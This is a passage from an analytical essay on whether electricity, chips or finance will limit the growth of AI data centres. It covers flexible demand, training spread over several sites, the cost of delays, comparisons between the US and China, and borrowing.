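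Large off-grid solar sites also have trouble cutting off short circuits. A gas-driven generator sends five to ten times its normal current into a short circuit, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries and solar panels connect through electronics that supply only about 1.2 to 2 times the normal current, which may not be enough to trip the breakers. Developers can add large spinning machines to supply the extra current, but this raises the cost.

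For now, batteries are more useful at gas-powered or grid-connected sites, where they smooth sudden swings in demand. Solar power could still save a lot of gas, but nobody has shown that it can run a gigawatt data centre without the grid or another backup.

### Cutting demand at peak hours

Grids have to be large enough for a few hours of very high demand each year, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in the busiest hours can use this spare capacity before anyone builds new plants or lines.

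Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites research by Norris and colleagues (2025), who found that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if they reduced their power use for 22 hours a year. Even a site that shut down completely for those hours would lose only about 0.25% of its yearly energy.

The 76 GW is about three-quarters of what Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres could demand by the end of the decade. It is compatible with the forecast that spare capacity will run out by 2027, because the forecast assumes customers want full power at peak hours.

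A data centre can cut its grid demand by pausing training, moving work elsewhere, or using batteries and backup generators. For example, ERCOT's new rules allow a 150 MW site to connect at full size if it agrees to drop to 100 MW when lines are overloaded. They also allow a 1,000 MW site with its own generators to connect, provided it never takes more than 100 MW from the grid. But both options are part of Batch Zero, which stopped in August.

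Texas has long treated power plants similarly. It connects them before finishing the upgrades, and they reduce their output when the lines are full. This partly explains why its queue for power plants moves faster than any other in the country. Across the organised American grids, 87% of the capacity in connection requests is still for guaranteed service, because plants without it can't earn payments for being available at peak hours.

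Flexible demand is probably the fastest way to free up tens of gigawatts, since it needs little new equipment. But the 76 GW is a national total, so a particular substation may not have room. Heatwaves can also force many sites in a region to cut back at once, which limits how much work they can move to one another. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect contracts and regulations to slow the adoption of flexible demand.

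### Spreading one training run over distant sites

A company can also split its computing across several sites, so that it doesn't need several gigawatts in one place. Training is harder to split than inference, because every site has to work on the same version of the model.

Epoch AI worked out how this could be done for a 10 GW training run. Its hypothetical design has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects them. For each batch of training text, the sites do the following:

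1. Each site processes its share of the batch and calculates how the model's weights should change.
2. The sites exchange these changes and combine them.
3. Each site updates its copy of the model in the same way and starts on the next batch.

The example model has 72 trillion weights and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That requires about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run allows about 4.8 seconds for each. If every change is a 16-bit number and the fibre carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, an exchange takes

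72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds,

or about 0.22 seconds including the signal's travel time. That is less than 5% of the 4.8 seconds, so the run would take at most five days longer, even if the chips did nothing during each exchange. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Companies already use parts of this method. Google trained its Gemini models across several sites, according to the web page *multicluster training*, and Nvidia has tested a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard and Meta, describes training across buildings and regions as a requirement for rapid scaling.

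Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over much slower links, of only 2–5 billion bits per second. Slower links suffice because the sites work separately for longer before they exchange updates. The method's average test accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. The results are promising, but Epoch AI's example model is 6,000 times larger.

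Spare power may be the harder problem. Rock Springs in Maryland, the largest plant in Epoch AI's design, generates only 2% of what it could because it runs only at peak demand, when the PJM grid that includes Maryland needs every plant it has. A data centre there would have to cut its demand at those times, so the design depends on flexible demand as well as fibre.

Each of the 23 sites would also need its own permits and connections, although smaller sites are easier to place. Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants probably wouldn't have that much capacity available, and expects companies to prefer large single sites for as long as they can find them. It still concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much. Its argument about networking is convincing, but the design doesn't show how quickly companies could get permission to build the sites.

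### What delays do to growth

None of these bottlenecks limits how much energy the world can produce, so rising world output is still a good reason not to expect a physical ceiling. It doesn't prevent local delays, though, because new solar farms in China can't supply a data centre in Virginia that is waiting for a transformer.

How much a delay matters depends on whether it keeps getting longer. The power capacity of the largest AI site has recently grown 2.3-fold a year. If every new site opened two years late, the largest site at any given date would have about a fifth of the power it would have had on schedule. But once the delay had taken effect, capacity would grow at the same rate as before.

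If waits keep lengthening, growth slows. Between 2005 and 2023, the median connection wait for American power plants rose by about two months a year. If the wait for data centres rose at the same pace, sites started a year apart would open 14 months apart, and growth would fall from 2.3-fold to about 2-fold a year. Developers can make up some of the lost time by applying earlier, but early applications are one reason the queues are so long.

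## What AI companies will pay for power, and whether chips or money run short first

AI companies may be able to pay to avoid some of these delays, because electricity is only a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI made this argument in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which called power less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues the same, citing xAI, which used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days.

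### The cost of one gigawatt for a year

Anthropic's recent deals put the cost of AI chips, servers and the buildings to hold them at about $45 billion per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors have committed $34.5 billion to buy just over 1 GW of Google's AI chips and their servers, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Other loans, worth $15.2 billion, will pay for buildings to hold 1.43 GW of computing equipment, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the total at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, The Information reported.

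To compare this with a year's electricity, the capital has to be spread over the life of the equipment:

1. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% interest, roughly the average rate on these loans, costs $8.19 billion a year.
2. Repaying $10.6 billion over ten years at 7.75%, the rate at one of the sites, costs $1.57 billion a year.
3. A site that draws an average of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.53 billion.

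| Cost per year | Electricity at 6 cents | Electricity at 18 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $8.19 billion | $8.19 billion |
| Buildings | $1.57 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Electricity | $0.53 billion | $1.58 billion |
| Total | $10.29 billion | $11.34 billion |
| Electricity's share | 5% | 14% |

Tripling the price of electricity raises the total cost by only 10%. Including staff and repairs would make electricity's share even smaller. But the price matters more once a company has paid off its chips and has only the buildings and electricity left to pay for. Electricity is then 25% of the cost at the ordinary price and 50% at the tripled price. Expensive power is therefore much more likely to make a company switch off old chips than to stop it buying new ones.

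### What a year's delay costs

If power is cheap compared with chips, companies should care more about getting it early than about getting it cheaply. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, tried to quantify this. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs about 131 MW at its peak. For each of 4,317 locations across the mainland United States, they designed the cheapest power system that could meet the site's full demand in 99% of hours.

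They compared a grid connection with three off-grid systems: gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One solar version converts the panels' direct current (DC) to the alternating current (AC) that ordinary grids use. The other keeps it as DC, which chips use, so it needs less equipment and wastes less power. The DC version was 18% cheaper on average.

To compare fast and slow options, the researchers added the value of the computing lost during the wait:

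adjusted cost per kWh = (building costs + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered,

with future costs and electricity both discounted at 7% a year. They valued lost computing at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market rent for an H100. A year's delay for 100,000 chips therefore costs about $2.1 billion.

| Power source | Assumed wait | Locations where it is cheapest | The same, if gas takes 3 years |
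|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, by region | 15% | 9% |
| Gas turbines | About 4 years | Almost none | 35% |

Grid power is usually much cheaper than solar if the value of lost computing is ignored. In West Texas the DC solar system delivers power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. For a site that draws about 100 MW on average, the difference is roughly $190 million a year, or $2.2 billion over 25 years after discounting. The site loses about the same amount by opening a year late, so solar roughly breaks even if it arrives one year sooner than the grid and is clearly better if it arrives two years sooner. This fits the study's result for East Texas, where a grid connection takes about three years and remains the cheapest option.

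Long cloudy spells affect the cost of solar more than average sunshine does, because a site needs enough panels and batteries to get through its longest one. In the study, solar power costs 21 cents in dry western Colorado and 61 cents in a foggy part of northern California, even though the two places get almost the same yearly sunlight.

The estimated value of lost computing is probably too high because it assumes that the chips sit idle until the power arrives. A company can often install them elsewhere or buy them later, and then it loses only some of the income. *The Compute Coalition*, from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site more than $500 million over its life. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the loss would be about $1.6 billion.

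This difference could reverse the result for solar. Newkirk and colleagues find that at a typical location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61. Carnegie's estimate implies a value of around 75 cents, which would make solar the better choice only in the sunniest places. But the more general finding about speed still holds, since Carnegie also concludes that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner.

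The two-year wait for solar is also uncertain. The study assumes developers can easily get land, at about 4 acres per megawatt of panels. The roughly 6 GW of panels needed for a steady gigawatt would cover about 100 square kilometres. Some of the DC safety equipment isn't on the market yet. The study also leaves out piston engines and gas fuel cells, which could avoid the wait for turbines. But it leaves out the cost of upgrading the grid for a large new customer too, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

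### What a higher offer can't buy

A company can move up the queue for power equipment by offering more, but the queue as a whole won't move faster until factories produce more. If twenty companies each want a transformer and only ten are available, ten companies will go without, however much they offer. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but that takes years.

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation because of a shortage of power equipment. The 12 GW probably covers only some projects, since SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new American data centres this year. The delays have slowed the industry, but it is still growing very fast. NYU DRI also reports that spending on data centre construction in April was running at nearly four times the previous year's pace.

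When AI companies outbid others for power, other customers pay more or go without. The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale power prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026, or up to 19 percentage points. Newkirk and colleagues cite a forecast for Virginia's legislature that data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill there.

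Between 2020 and 2025, electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that data centres don't inherently raise bills, because similar growth hasn't raised them by similar amounts everywhere. The IEA attributes the difference to how much spare supply a region has. If there is plenty, a new customer helps pay for existing plants and lines, and prices can fall, but if supply is tight, the new customer makes new investment necessary.

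Voters may object even if the effect is small. Denning (2025) notes in *We Need to Uberize the Power Grid for AI* that one in six American households is behind on its utility bills, and that rising bills featured in elections that put two Democrats on Georgia's utility commission. Brad Carson, a former congressman, argues in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* that it will be hard to persuade people to spend perhaps a trillion dollars on the grid for a technology they expect to take their jobs.

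*Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, from the America First Policy Institute, proposes making data centres pay for everything built to serve them. AI companies could probably afford it, since even tripled power costs would add only a tenth to the yearly cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. This would address complaints about electricity bills, but not objections to the noise, the gas turbines or AI itself, and counties could still refuse permits.

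### The smaller of two limits

A data centre needs both chips and power, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. The input that runs short first is the binding constraint. For chips and power,

usable compute = the smaller of (chips × compute per chip) and (power × compute per unit of power).

Suppose a company has a million H100s, each of which needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and other overhead, for a total of 1.5 GW. If the company has only 1.2 GW, it can run 800,000 of them, and buying more chips doesn't help. Another 0.1 GW would run about 67,000 more chips, which would earn $1.4 billion a year at $2.40 per chip-hour and use about $53 million of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company would therefore pay almost any normal price for that power. Once it has 1.5 GW, it has no use for extra power until more chips arrive.

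Epoch AI applied the same reasoning in an earlier study of whether scaling could continue to 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow, and the lowest estimate sets the limit.

Which input is scarcest depends on how much of each is available now, as well as how fast each grows. A teaching page from Stanford uses growth of 45% a year for chips and 15% for energy, and concludes that energy is the bottleneck. At those rates, energy would be the limit in the long run. But if there were enough power at the start to run 50% more chips than existed, chips would be the limit for almost two years.

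Growth rates show that power is likely to run short next. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips is growing 3.4-fold a year. Chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, so the power they need grows by a factor of 3.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.4. At that rate, it would rise from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 73 GW a year later. That one-year increase of 43 GW is more than a third of the 120 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. Unless the supply of chips grows more slowly than it has, many of them will lack power.

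### Which shortage is worse now

Chip supply seems likely to slow. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers also have limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to this memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers are still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

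Demand for computing is growing faster than the supply of either chips or power. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens people want from AI models, at current prices, is growing about tenfold a year. If chip capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples annually. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how large the models behind those tokens are. It also doesn't show whether chips or power are scarcer, because the capacity estimate assumes that every chip already has power.

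The claim that power is the main constraint on AI is often made with little evidence. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. Works in Progress also calls energy the bottleneck, though it says the problem is delivering it. The delayed data centres that NYU DRI describes are only indirect evidence, because their owners may have sent the chips elsewhere. A count of chips sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish such numbers.

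Epoch AI's emphasis has changed. Its earlier view, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, was that companies could probably get the chips and money they needed but might run short of power by 2030. The price argument is a reason to worry less about a power shortage, but companies would still have to wait for equipment.

Chips and power are probably both short at the moment, in different places. Companies order chips to match the power they expect to have, so the two shortages tend to appear together, and either a late substation or a late shipment of memory can hold up a particular site. Which shortage eases first may matter more. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's findings, gives a wait of one to two years for high-end memory and five years for gas turbines. If the memory shortage eases first, many more chips will need power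 towards the end of the decade.

### The United States and China

People often say that the United States is short of power and China is short of chips. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs and found that people there treated power as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). According to the Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, though most of it was wind and solar.

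China has trouble getting the best chips because the United States restricts their export. Spare power can make up for inefficient chips. If Chinese chips needed twice as much power for the same work, matching a gigawatt of American chips would take an extra 8.76 TWh a year, less than 2% of the electricity China added in 2025. But spare power can't make up for a shortage of chips. *Why America Wins*, a scenario analysis from the AI Futures Project, puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 15% and predicts that China will compete by concentrating most of that capacity in a single national project.

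So far, a lack of chips has held China back more than a lack of power has held back the United States, which still dominates AI data centre construction. But the technology analyst Azeem Azhar argues that once competitive Chinese chips are available, China's ability to add power quickly could let its companies run huge training clusters. American companies would gain less from a sudden increase in chip supply if they were still waiting for substations.

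### When money could run out

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The IEA says these investments have become too large for companies to fund by themselves, so construction now depends on lenders and on what they expect AI to earn.

Lenders have been willing to finance the leading developers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Broadcom, an Anthropic supplier that profits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion carries an interest rate of 5.75%, while investors charged 8.5% on another $4.5 billion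 lent without the guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Smaller companies may find it harder to raise money. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. These companies rent out AI chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them. Broadcom's guarantees also have a weakness, because if AI revenue disappointed, its own business would suffer just when it had to pay Anthropic's lenders.

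Expanding American AI data centres from about 15 GW at the end of 2025 to Ostrovsky's 100 GW by the end of 2030 would cost roughly $3.8 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt. That is around $770 billion a year, not much more than the $670 billion of 2026. But the IEA expects technology companies' capital spending to rise by 75% this year. Three more years of growth at that rate would raise annual spending from $670 billion to $3.6 trillion, or 11% of current American GDP. Investors would need to see enormous profits from AI before funding that, so money could well run out before power does if spending keeps growing this fast.

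### How better chips move the limits

Raising one limit on a company's computing helps only until the company reaches the next. If a company has enough power for 100 units of computing, chips for 120 and money for 130, a 50% increase in power raises its computing by only 20%. Adding chips as well would raise it to 130, the most the company could afford.

More efficient chips let a company do more computing with the same power, but they can also turn a shortage of chips into a shortage of power if each new chip draws more than the one it replaces. Suppose a new chip does twice as much computing as the old one and draws 1.43 times as much power, so it is 40% more efficient. A company with a fixed amount of power can replace its old chips and get 40% more computing. If the company instead has spare power but can buy only a fixed number of chips, choosing the new ones doubles its computing and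 raises its power use by 43%.

Cheaper chips would also weaken the price argument. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2025 that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy", according to the America First Policy Institute. That would require the cost of chips to fall much faster than the power they need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects only a small move in this direction. The total cost of computing equivalent to one H100 falls from $50,000 to $15,000 in its projection, while the power needed falls from 1.3 to 0.55 kilowatts. The cost per kilowatt therefore drops by about 30%, which would raise electricity's share in the one-gigawatt example from 5% to about 7%. Anthropic's deals, at $45 billion per gigawatt, don't yet show even that drop.
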